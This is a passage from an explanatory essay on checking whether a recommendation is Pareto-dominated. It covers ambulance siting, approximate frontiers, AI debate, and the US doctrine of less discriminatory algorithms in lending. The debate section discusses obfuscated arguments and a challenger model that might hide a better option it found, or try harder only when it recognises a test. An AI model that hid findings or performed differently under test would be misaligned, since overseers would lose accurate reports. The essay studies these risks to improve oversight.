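A partial proof is useful too. If the software has shown only that no plan has a total below $4.55m, a plan that dominates B might still exist, but its gains would be worth at most $50,000 on these weights. For example, it could cut 30 seconds from the median time or 20 seconds from the worst-district time, with the other scores unchanged.

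Every weight has to be positive. If cost had a weight of zero, another plan might be just as fast as the one with the lowest total, but cheaper. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) explains that a plan chosen with a zero weight is certain to be Pareto-optimal only if no other plan ties with it.

Some non-dominated options don't have the best total under any weights. Suppose the service has only these three plans and considers only two criteria:

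| Plan | Worst-district response (min) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | $3.0m |
| K | 16 | $2.0m |
| L | 14 | $2.6m |

Neither J nor K dominates L. But L has a lower total than J only if a minute is worth less than $100,000, and a lower total than K only if a minute is worth more than $300,000. No value satisfies both conditions, so L never has the lowest total. Mathematicians call such options *non-supported*, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. An option may therefore be non-dominated even if a reviewer can't find weights that favour it.

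Proving that a total is the best possible can also be hard. Bu and Tao note that the proof is easy when the values of items add up, but can be coNP-complete when they interact. The values of ambulance sites interact because a second vehicle adds little if the first already covers the same streets.

### Approximate frontiers

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, show that it is hard to determine whether a given option is exactly on the frontier, even for simple problems such as finding a route through a network, and even with only two criteria, such as time and cost. They propose approximating the frontier instead. An approximate frontier with a 5% margin is a set of options chosen so that, for every possible option, the set contains one that is at most 5% worse on each criterion.

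This set can be small even when the true frontier is huge. Suppose every ambulance plan has a median of 5–20 minutes, a worst-district time of 8–40 minutes and a cost of $1.5m–$3m. Dividing each range into steps of 5% gives 29, 33 and 15 steps, or 29 × 33 × 15 = 14,355 boxes. Two plans in the same box differ by at most 5% on each criterion, so keeping one plan from each occupied box is enough, however many plans there are. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of criteria, though. Two more criteria with 30 steps each would bring it to about 12.9 million.

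If a reviewer compares B with every plan in such a set and finds none that beats it on all three criteria, then no plan anywhere beats B by more than about 5% on all three. If one did, some plan in the set would be within 5% of it and would also beat B. This rules out, for example, a plan with a median of 7 minutes, a worst-district time of 12 minutes and a cost of $1.8m.

An approximate frontier can show that plan B is close to the best available, but not that nothing dominates it. Plan G from earlier has a median of 7.4 minutes, a worst-district time of 12 minutes and a cost of $1.9m. It dominates B, but it costs the same and is only slightly faster on the median. The frontier might represent G by a plan with a median of 7.7 minutes, a worst-district time of 12.5 minutes and a cost of $1.95m, which doesn't dominate B because it costs more. For two criteria, *One-Exact Approximate Pareto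 Sets* (2019) mentions algorithms that allow a margin on only one of them, which reduces this problem.

Finding the set may still be hard. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove that it can be built quickly exactly when the *gap problem* can be solved quickly. In *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (2008), solving the gap problem means taking a target score on each criterion and either finding an option that meets every target or establishing that no option beats them all by more than the margin. A reviewer could pose this problem directly, with targets slightly better than B's scores so that B itself can't be the answer.

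Fast methods exist for routes and for spanning trees, which connect every point in a network without loops. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that there is no general fast method for cutting a network in two while minimizing two kinds of weight on the removed links, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. When any blend of two solutions is also a solution, approximation with several linear criteria is little harder than with one. This applies to allocating crew hours, but not to deciding which stations to build, because a service can't build half a station.

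A smaller set is easier for people to use. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) reports that, with two criteria and a fast method for the gap problem, an algorithm can find a set at most twice as large as the smallest one. No fast algorithm can improve on that factor of two in general unless P = NP.

### What a failed search shows

A reviewer who can't certify a plan can still look for a better one. Suppose the reviewer draws 10,000 ambulance plans at random and none dominates the recommended one. If a share q of all plans dominated it, the chance of drawing none of them would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.03%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than that.

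But 0.03% of 847,660,528 plans is about 254,000, so the search could have missed that many dominating plans. If only one exists, the reviewer would have to examine 95% of all plans, or about 805 million, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Random search is better at catching poor recommendations. If 1% of plans dominate the recommended one, 300 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Because it needs so few draws, random search is a practical first check, especially when nobody knows how the system chose its plan.

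A reviewer can also start from the recommended plan and change it. Moving one of the 10 vehicles to one of the 30 empty sites gives 300 plans, and moving two gives another 19,575. This may work better than random draws if good plans tend to resemble each other. But these plans aren't a random sample, so finding no dominating plan among them puts no limit on the share of dominating plans elsewhere. A search like this can also miss improvements that need more changes at once, as in the sports league, where the only improvement moved three players together.

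Open-ended decisions have no list of options to sample from. If the question is how to reach patients sooner, the alternatives include training volunteers, sending nurses by car, changing how call handlers rank emergencies, and ideas nobody has had yet. A reviewer could ask a model for 10,000 proposals, but these would reflect what the model tends to suggest. Without a defined set of options, the reviewer can't estimate what share of them beat the recommendation, and can report only who searched, how, and for how long.

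### Challengers and debate

The reviewer can ask a second model to search for an option that dominates the recommendation, then check only what it finds. Checking means scoring that one alternative, confirming that it is available, and comparing it with the recommendation on each criterion. A false claim of dominance takes time to check, but it can't lead the reviewer to reject a good recommendation as long as they don't rely on the second model's scores.

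Debate, a proposed method of AI oversight, uses an opponent in a similar way. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the example of two agents asked where someone should go on vacation. If one agent answers "Alaska", the judge can't tell whether a better answer exists. But if the other replies "Bali", the judge only has to compare two places. The first agent can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second can point to an expedited service. In a dominance check, this exchange would be about whether the alternative is available.

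In the formal model of debate, a judge who examines a single answer can settle questions in NP. With an opponent, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts x?" Let x be the recommended plan and y any alternative. Suppose the judge accepts x unless y dominates it. The judge then compares only one pair of plans. If the opponent always names a dominating plan when one exists, its failure to name one proves that x is non-dominated.

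A judge can have little to read even when the question is complicated. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. In theory, 23 bits are enough for a question that a circuit with a million components could answer. But this counts only the judge's reading, and the opponent still has to find the dominating plan.

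Irving and colleagues allow the debaters unlimited computing power, and they leave open, as an empirical question, whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In their only experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is some evidence that an opponent can help a weak judge, but finding a revealing pixel is much easier than searching 847 million plans.

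A challenger's failure to name a dominating alternative is stronger evidence that none exists when the challenger finds more of those that do. Suppose 40% of recommendations are dominated, close to the rate in Lo's housing audit, and the reviewer catches every false claim.

| Chance of finding a dominating alternative when one exists | Chance that the recommendation is dominated if the challenger finds nothing |
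|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 0% | 40% |

A reviewer can estimate the first column by testing the challenger on recommendations already known to be dominated. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the alternatives people already know about are probably easier to find.

A recommender can also make the challenger's job harder. Suppose it divides all the plans into 1,000 groups and claims, for each group, that no plan in it dominates B. The challenger may suspect that one of these claims is false but be unable to tell which. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and note that it arose in earlier experiments with debate. In their version of debate, the challenger assigns a probability to each claim instead of having to find the flaw, and the recommender has to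 show that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. If neither side can locate a flaw, the challenger wins.

This protects the judge against false claims, but it can also make the judge reject true ones. The method accepts only *stable* arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the separate claims don't greatly change the conclusion. The argument from 1,000 groups seems to fail this test. If each claim independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 37%, while at 99.99% it is 90%. The main results also concern questions for which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that can be checked efficiently, and certifying Pareto-optimality isn't known to be such a question.

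A challenger may also find a better option but not report it. It might come from the same developer as the recommender, or its training might have taught it to agree with confident answers. Rewarding it only for dominating alternatives that the reviewer has verified encourages it to search. Testing it on known cases also helps, unless it can recognise the tests and tries harder on them than on real recommendations.

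## Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

US discrimination law has a rule that works much like a dominance check, with the plaintiff as the challenger. It belongs to the doctrine of *disparate impact*, which lets people challenge a policy that looks neutral but harms one protected group more than others without good reason. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent. *Disparate treatment*, by contrast, means discriminating deliberately or explicitly taking a characteristic such as race or sex into account. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The doctrine matters for automated decisions because a credit or hiring model can produce large disparities that nobody intended, even if it never receives data on race or sex.

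### The three steps of a case

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, set out how a case proceeds when a lender uses a model to decide who gets a loan:

1. The plaintiff shows that the model produces a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women.
2. The lender can reply that the model serves a legitimate business need, for example because it predicts defaults reasonably accurately.
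3. The plaintiff can still win by presenting a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning another practice that serves the same need equally well with a smaller disparity.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a similar test for housing in 2013, according to National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026).

The options in this check are whole models, not decisions about single applicants. Suppose a lender uses the first model in this table and a plaintiff proposes the other three.

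| Model | Accuracy | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 85% | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| P | 85% | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| Q | 83% | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| R | 87% | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Model P is as accurate as the current model and has a smaller gap, so it dominates the current model and is a less discriminatory alternative. Model Q nearly closes the gap but is less accurate. A court would have to decide how much accuracy a fairer result is worth to prefer Model Q, and the third step doesn't require that. Model R also dominates the current model, but it doesn't help the plaintiff because the gap is unchanged. The legal rule is slightly narrower than Pareto dominance because the strict improvement must be in disparity.

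Alternatives like P are often available because of *model multiplicity*. Developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people, and some of these models have smaller gaps than others.

### Why good results on past data aren't enough

A court needs data to compare two models. Once a lender has used a model, anyone with its decisions and the applicants' demographic details can work out the gap in approval rates between groups. Accuracy is harder to measure, because a loan can take years to repay and nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. One apparent solution is to measure accuracy on the older data the lender used to build the model, and to measure that gap on later applicants.

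Laufer and colleagues prove that this test is too easy to pass. If no two applicants are identical, some rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second. Such a rule could approve everyone in the old data who repaid their loan, reject everyone in it who defaulted, and approve every later applicant, which would make it useless to a lender.

A court would dismiss a rule this crude, but no sharp line separates it from ordinary machine learning. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts that an applicant will behave like the most similar person in its records, is also perfectly accurate on its own training data, because each applicant's closest match there is their own record. A large enough neural network can fit its training data perfectly too. A plaintiff who only has to beat the lender's figures on existing data will therefore almost always succeed.

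Developers normally avoid this problem by testing a model on data they kept out of training. In court, no such data remains, because the plaintiff can look at all the data while building the alternative. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Under this definition, the court has to ask how the alternative would perform on future applicants.

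Comparing the lender's model with the plaintiff's alternative is fairly simple when both come from the same class, such as decision trees with at most five levels. Neither is more likely to have memorised the data, so a court can compare their results on a representative dataset. The comparison is harder if the lender used a simple logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, and the plaintiff offers a complex neural network. The network may do better on every available measure and still do worse on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues think courts must settle such cases one at a time. The scores in this dominance check therefore depend partly on expert judgement, and two experts may disagree about whether the alternative dominates.

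The choice of data also affects the verdict. Suppose a lender has two models that look the same before launch and picks one arbitrarily. After a year of applications, the other model appears to have a smaller gap. If the court counts the later data, the plaintiff can present the unused model as an alternative, although the lender could not have told the two apart when it chose. With enough near-identical models, a plaintiff could nearly always find one that happened to do better.

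Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should use only the earlier data to decide whether the lender did something wrong. All the data together gives the best forecast for deciding which model the lender should use from now on. A court that applies one definition to both questions has to accept either some unfair findings of liability or some missed improvements. Laufer and colleagues don't try to resolve this tradeoff.

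### When a model with no disparity exists

A lender might argue in its defense that any reduction in disparity must make its model less useful. Laufer and colleagues work out when this is true. They measure a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of applicants who get approved among those who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share who get approved among those who would default. λ sets how much false approvals count relative to correct ones.

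Let group 1 be the group with the higher *base rate*, which here means the share of people who would repay. A model with no disparity and at least the same utility exists exactly when the current model's utility is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates.

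To see where this comes from, take 500 applicants in each group, of whom 300 in group 1 and 200 in group 2 would repay, and let λ be 2. A perfect model approves exactly those 500 people. Its utility is 1, but it approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. A lender could close the gap in two ways:

- It could reject 100 people in group 1 who would repay. The true positive rate falls to 400/500, so utility falls to 0.8.
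- It could approve 100 people in group 2 who would default. The false positive rate rises to 100/500, and since λ is 2, utility falls to 0.6.

Rejecting people in group 1 reduces utility less, so U* is 0.8. If the lender's real model approves 85% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default, its utility is 0.65, and a model with no disparity could match it. A much better model, with rates of 96% and 3%, has a utility of 0.90. Any model that matches it must have some disparity, but that disparity could be as low as 10 points.

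On the real datasets Laufer and colleagues examined, the limit applied only at accuracy levels that no realistic model would reach. This weakens the lender's general argument but doesn't give the plaintiff an alternative, because the calculation assumes that somebody knows exactly who will repay and closes the gap by treating people differently according to their group, which could itself be disparate treatment. Laufer and colleagues accept that a reasonable model can't achieve every combination that is theoretically possible.

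### How hard it is to find one

A lender could also argue that searching for an alternative takes too much computation. Laufer and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a lender that knows everything about its population of applicants. Their proof starts from Subset Sum, as the hardness proof for the sports league does. Their version of Subset Sum asks whether some of the numbers in a given set of positive and negative whole numbers add up to zero.

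The proof turns each number into a batch of applicants with identical records, and the size of the batch is twice the number's absolute value. Positive numbers become batches in group 1 and negative numbers become batches in group 2, so the numbers 3, 5 and −8 give batches of 6 and 10 in group 1 and a batch of 16 in group 2. Everyone in these batches would repay. One more person in group 1 would also repay, and is the only person the current rule approves. The proof then adds people who would default, so that the groups are equal in size and approving the added people would lower utility too much.

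The current rule's disparity comes from a single person, so only an exact balance between the groups can improve on it. Approving nobody would balance the groups but have no utility. A rule can't distinguish between people with identical records, so it has to approve or reject each batch as a whole. Approving all three batches gives 16 people from each group and no disparity. If the last number were −9, the batch in group 2 would contain 18 people, and no combination of batches would balance. Finding a less discriminatory rule therefore means finding numbers that add up to zero.

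This is a weaker excuse for lenders than it seems. Laufer and colleagues argue that if courts ignore trivial reductions in disparity, a lender with full information can quickly find an alternative whenever a worthwhile one exists. The method resembles the usual one for approximating Subset Sum. It rounds each batch's effect on disparity to coarse units and, for each possible total, keeps only the combination with the highest utility. A lender whose model is within the margin courts ignore of the best possible one would then face little risk, while a plaintiff who found a large improvement would have some evidence that the lender didn't search properly.

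The margin has to be a fixed amount, such as half a percentage point. The paper's appendix instead defines it as a ratio and omits the proof. But in the example above, any reduction at all requires an exact balance, so a fast method for the ratio version would also solve Subset Sum. The result also assumes full information about the population. A real lender has only a sample, although Laufer and colleagues point to other work on training models that are both accurate and close to the lowest disparity.

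### An experiment with retrained models

Laufer and colleagues tested how much a simple search achieves on two public datasets, with sex as the protected characteristic. Adult contains 32,561 records from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit contains 1,000 records and is used to predict who is creditworthy.

For each setting, they trained 10,000 versions of a model, either by resampling the training data or by changing the random seed. They then drew up to 100 versions at random, picked the one with the lowest disparity on a second set of data, and measured its disparity on a third set not used in the choice. They repeated this 2,000 times. For Adult, the table compares the chosen model with the average of the versions drawn. An asterisk marks a change that went in the same direction in at least 95% of repetitions.

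| Model | What varied | Change in disparity | Change in utility | Choice really had the lowest disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | training data | −0.0453* | −0.0110 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | training data | −0.0170* | −0.0189* | 64% |
| Random forest | random seed | −0.0058* | +0.0130* | 30% |
| Random forest | training data | −0.0096* | +0.0119* | 37% |

The random forests, which combine many decision trees, improved on both criteria. With resampled data, the gap in selection rates fell by about one percentage point while utility rose by 0.0119, so the chosen model dominates the average one. A court might still consider one point too small to count. The logistic regression reduced disparity more but lost utility, so it would fail the third step of a case. For the decision tree, the loss of utility wasn't statistically significant, so its status is unclear.

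On the German Credit dataset, which is much smaller and had only a tiny disparity to begin with, the search did not significantly reduce disparity with any model. The chosen model had the lowest disparity on new data in only 0.4–1.8% of repetitions, compared with the 1% expected from picking one of the 100 at random.

These searches didn't optimize for utility, and they covered only models similar to the starting one. Training models directly to reduce disparity might work better. The results show that improvements can sometimes be found with little effort, but two small public datasets aren't enough to establish how common they are in lending or hiring.

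The last column of the table also matters in court. Even on Adult, a lender searching with resampled random forests would usually have rejected a model that later had a smaller gap than the one it chose. Each measured gap is partly due to chance, so if one model has a gap of 12.1 points on the lender's data and another has 12.4, the order could easily reverse among new applicants. Testing more models makes the lender more likely to reject the one that later has the smallest gap.

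Some legal scholars have suggested penalising firms that considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues advise against this, because firms that search honestly routinely reject such models. A penalty would also favour a lender that tested only one model, since a plaintiff would have no rejected models to find. A fairer test would compare what the lender knew about each model when it chose. The lender would have to explain its choice if it had rejected a model that it saw was equally accurate and had a clearly smaller gap between groups.

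### Testing when some outcomes are missing

The experiment used data in which every outcome was known. Lenders, however, know only whether the people they approved repaid, and judges who decide on bail learn only whether the people they released committed misconduct. Economists and computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop statistical tests that check algorithms for Pareto dominance in such cases. The tests use three criteria: the average error in each of two groups, and the size of the difference between the groups on a chosen fairness measure.

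Their most cautious method makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It checks whether the current algorithm would be non-dominated under any possible set of outcomes for the rejected applicants. If not, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This corresponds to dominance in every state.

Suppose a lender approves people with a certain kind of credit history, and 70% of them default in each group. If these people make up the same share of applicants in both groups, rejecting them would reduce errors in both groups and leave the approval gap unchanged. The lender can work this out without knowing anything about the people it turned down. But because the gap is unchanged, the new rule, like model R, isn't a less discriminatory alternative. This cautious method also works only when accuracy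 is measured by the rate of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates.

With a stronger assumption, Liu and colleagues can estimate the whole frontier and test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They assume that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. They can then give extra weight to approved applicants of kinds that the lender rarely approves, to represent similar people whose outcomes are missing.

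This assumption fails if a loan officer also relied on something the records leave out, such as an impression from an interview that predicted repayment. The method also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, but a lender with a fixed cut-off has no outcomes for people below it. The paper is a preliminary draft dated October 2026, and Liu and colleagues are still working on the software and on applications to real data.

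A test like this can give evidence that a better model exists without identifying one the lender could use. The third step of a case traditionally requires a specific alternative, so a court would have to decide whether evidence that one exists is enough.

### Who has to search

Under the traditional three-step test, the plaintiff must find the less discriminatory alternative, so the court doesn't have to certify that nothing better exists. But the plaintiff may need a court order to get the lender's data, and must then pay someone to build models. A plaintiff may therefore fail to find an alternative only because the search was poor.

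In a 2023 article that Laufer and colleagues discuss, Emily Black and colleagues argue that firms should themselves conduct a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. A firm already has the data and trains many models before choosing one, so comparing their disparities adds little work. Searching can also prevent harm, whereas a lawsuit begins only after somebody has lost a loan or a job. Consumer groups have asked regulators to state clearly that they expect firms to search. By early 2025, several federal and state agencies had told firms to do so.

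The profit motive gives lenders a reason to prefer an accurate model, but no reason to choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate ones, which is the choice at issue. This answers an objection recorded in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the main rules on credit discrimination. An industry group told the CFPB that lenders need no such duty because they already have every reason to lend to people who will repay.

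A more serious objection is that firms have to consider race or sex to search for less discriminatory alternatives. The CFPB worries that the threat of liability leads lenders to use protected characteristics when they design policies, which discrimination law was meant to stop. In a proposal published in August, HUD (2026) similarly argues that organisations have to investigate racial outcomes to avoid liability, and may then treat people differently by race to change those outcomes.

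The search that Laufer and colleagues tested partly avoids this, because the developer uses sex only to choose between finished models, which never use it to make a decision. That may satisfy somebody who objects only to treating individual applicants differently, but somebody who thinks that a firm should never choose a policy because of its effect on a group will still object. Better search methods can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what equal treatment requires.

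### Which disparity and which business need

A plaintiff and a firm can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether an alternative qualifies as less discriminatory, because they can measure discrimination differently. Suppose a lender's current model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, while an alternative approves 30% and 20%. The alternative is fairer by the difference in approval rates, which falls from 15 points to 10. It is less fair by their ratio, because women go from being 75% as likely as men to get a loan to only 67% as likely. Other measures compare error rates, such as how often the model rejects people in each group who would have repaid.

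The business need can be just as hard to define. In this table, utility is again the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate.

| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Utility if λ = 1 | Utility if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Alternative | 70% | 12% | 0.58 | 0.46 |

If the alternative has a smaller gap, it qualifies when λ is 2 but not when λ is 1. Because λ is a weight, a single score for "business need" includes a tradeoff that the dominance check seemed to avoid. A court could instead require the alternative to match the current model on both rates. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun constrain both kinds of error this way, as Laufer and colleagues describe. This requirement removes the weight but makes it harder for any alternative to qualify. In this example, neither model would be at least as good as the other on both rates.

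A plaintiff can also challenge what the model predicts or the data behind it. A lender could plausibly aim for repayment within two years or profit over ten, and the best model for one goal may be poor at the other. An alternative doesn't have to be a model. Laufer and colleagues set these challenges aside to keep their analysis manageable, but a court may have to consider them.

### Where the rule stands in 2026

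The federal government has been withdrawing its support for disparate-impact claims since April 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. As the CFPB quotes it, the order commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The president also told agencies to make enforcement a low priority. By January 2026, three federal regulators of banks and lenders had removed disparate impact from their documents and examinations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026).

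The order's effect differs between areas of law because an agency can repeal its own rules but can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

**Employment.** Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, is withdrawing its guidance on how employers can justify a hiring test that produces a disparity. It sent a final rule rescinding it for White House review on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion under which common procedures such as aptitude tests would be presumed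 job-related. Plaintiffs would have to prove what caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that produces less of it. The opinion is the executive branch's position and doesn't bind courts, but it would make the search for alternatives even more important.

**Housing.** The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its rules on how such claims work and leave the matter to the courts. The removal was still a proposal when HUD published its further notice on 10 August. If HUD removes the rules, the claims will survive, but the three-step test will depend on what judges decide.

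The change is greatest in lending, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. Federal regulations had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977, based on congressional reports from the 1970s. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule that the act does not authorise these claims, arguing that its text prohibits discrimination but never refers to the effects of a lender's actions. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most opposed to the rule. Some critics argued that the act does contain such language, and others that these claims matter more as lenders adopt AI. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington, D.C. seeks to overturn it, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

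**Federally funded programmes.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, although agencies had written broader regulations. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations in December 2025, and HUD proposed in August 2026 to do the same.

The CFPB's lending rule leaves state discrimination laws unchanged, including those that recognise disparate impact, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which singles out New Jersey. Laufer and colleagues list New Jersey and New York regulators among those that have told firms to look for less discriminatory algorithms. The fair-housing organisation NFHA (2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September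 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in housing, lending and employment.

A lender's legal exposure now depends on the product and the state. A plaintiff can still challenge a mortgage model under the Fair Housing Act, but may have to rely on state law to challenge a model for credit cards or unsecured personal loans, unless a court overturns the federal lending rule.

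## What passes the screen

A reviewer who certifies that no available option dominates the recommended one may still have little evidence that the recommendation is good, because even options picked at random often pass this screen when there are several criteria.

### How many options pass by chance

Let M(n, k) be the expected number of non-dominated options among n options with k criteria. Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005), in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*, give a formula for options with random scores:

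M(n, 1) = 1

M(n, k) = M(1, k−1)/1 + M(2, k−1)/2 + … + M(n, k−1)/n

The formula assumes that an option's score on one criterion is unrelated to its scores on the others, and that ties are rare.

With two criteria, we can calculate the expected number of non-dominated options among 100 by ranking them from best to worst on the first criterion. Only an option higher in this ranking can dominate a given option, so the option in place i is non-dominated exactly when it has the best second score among the first i. The second scores are independent of the ranking, so each of the first i options is equally likely to have the best one, and the option in place i is non-dominated with probability 1/i. Adding these probabilities gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

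The same reasoning works with more criteria. The option in place i is non-dominated if none of the options above it dominates it on the other k − 1 criteria. On average, M(i, k−1) of the first i options are non-dominated on those criteria, so the chance that the option in place i is one of them is M(i, k−1)/i.

| Options | 2 criteria | 3 criteria | 4 criteria | 5 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
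| 100 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 27.9 | 43.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 28.8 | 76.5 | 157.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 104 | 509 | 1,880 |

In the original ambulance table, three of the four plans (B, C and D) were non-dominated. If four plans had random scores on three criteria, an average of 2.9 would be non-dominated, so passing the screen is hardly evidence that anyone designed B, C and D well.

Passing the screen is stronger evidence of a careful choice when the list is long and the criteria are few. Suppose a careless system picks one of 100 options at random, while a careful one always picks from the frontier. With two criteria, the careless system passes 5% of the time, so the careful one is about 19 times as likely to pass. With five criteria, the careless system passes 44% of the time, so the careful one is only 2.3 times as likely to pass.

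With enough criteria, almost every option passes the screen. The chance that one random option dominates another is 1/2ᵏ, because it has to win on all k criteria. A list of 100 options contains 9,900 ordered pairs, so with 20 criteria there is less than a 1% chance that any option dominates any other. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that a long list of n options has many dominated options when the number of criteria is well below about 2 × log₂ n, and almost certainly none when it is well above. This threshold is about 13 criteria for 100 options and 20 for 1,000. Doubling the number of options raises it by only two, so a reviewer can't make up for a long list of criteria by collecting more options.

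Godfrey and colleagues point out that ties make the frontier smaller. Many flats in Lo's housing data had the same number of bedrooms, which may be why the frontier held only about 18 of the 606 qualifying flats, rather than the 25 or so the formula gives.

### Criteria that agree and criteria that conflict

Real scores are rarely independent. If two criteria rank every option in the same order, only the top option is non-dominated, but if every gain on one criterion brings a loss on the other, every option is non-dominated.

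Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013), in *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions*, study the second kind of case, using the example of hotels, where a good location usually means a high price. Their model gives each option random scores between 0 and 1, with lower being better. For two criteria, they remove every option whose scores add up to less than 1, which excludes hotels that are both cheap and close to the beach. Of n remaining options, about √(πn) − 1 are then expected to be non-dominated, or 17 out of 100, compared with 5 for independent scores. With three criteria and a similar cut-off, the expected number is about 46 instead of 14. If the conflict is so strong that all the options have the same total, all 100 are non-dominated.

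Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, varied the amount of conflict in artificial problems with 18 yes-or-no choices, which give 262,144 options. They checked every option in 30 problems for each setting. Converted from the proportions they report, the frontiers had roughly these sizes:

| Criteria | Mild conflict (correlation −0.2) | Strong agreement (correlation 0.9) |
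|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 3 |
| 5 | 26,000 | 26 |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but with five criteria the difference is a factor of about a thousand. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) also finds fewer non-dominated options as the correlation rises.

Value-laden recommendations are difficult to review because criteria such as cost and fairness conflict. The same conflict means that dominance screening removes the fewest options in these decisions, where reviewers most need help.

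### Terrible options that pass

Quoteslyfe's *Amartya Sen Quotes* (2026) attributes to Sen, without naming a book, the remark that a society can be Pareto optimal and still "perfectly disgusting". For example, if one person owns everything and would mind losing any of it, nobody else can gain without making that person worse off.

The ambulance service has options like this too. Suppose plan S parks every vehicle in the city centre, with a median response of 5.8 minutes, a worst-district response of 75 minutes and a yearly cost of $2.1m. Compared with plan C, which costs the same, it is 42 seconds faster at the median and 56 minutes slower in the worst district. None of the plans in the table dominates it, because it has the lowest median. Closing the service would also pass the screen, because it costs nothing and any plan that runs even one ambulance costs more.

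Plan A fails the screen, while plan S and closure both pass. Most people would still choose A over either of them. A is a poor recommendation because B is available, but an option that passes the screen isn't necessarily better than one that fails. If developers penalised a system only for recommending dominated options, it could avoid the penalty by switching from A to S.

### Options that lose to a mixture

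Some options pass even though they aren't the best on any single criterion and don't have the best weighted total under any weights. Plan L from earlier is one. It reaches the worst district in 14 minutes for $2.6m a year, while J takes 10 minutes for $3.0m and K takes 16 minutes for $2.0m. Neither J nor K dominates L.

If the service ran J on half the days and K on the other half, it would average 13 minutes and $2.5m, which is better than L on both criteria. Any schedule that uses J on more than a third but less than 60% of days also beats L on both.

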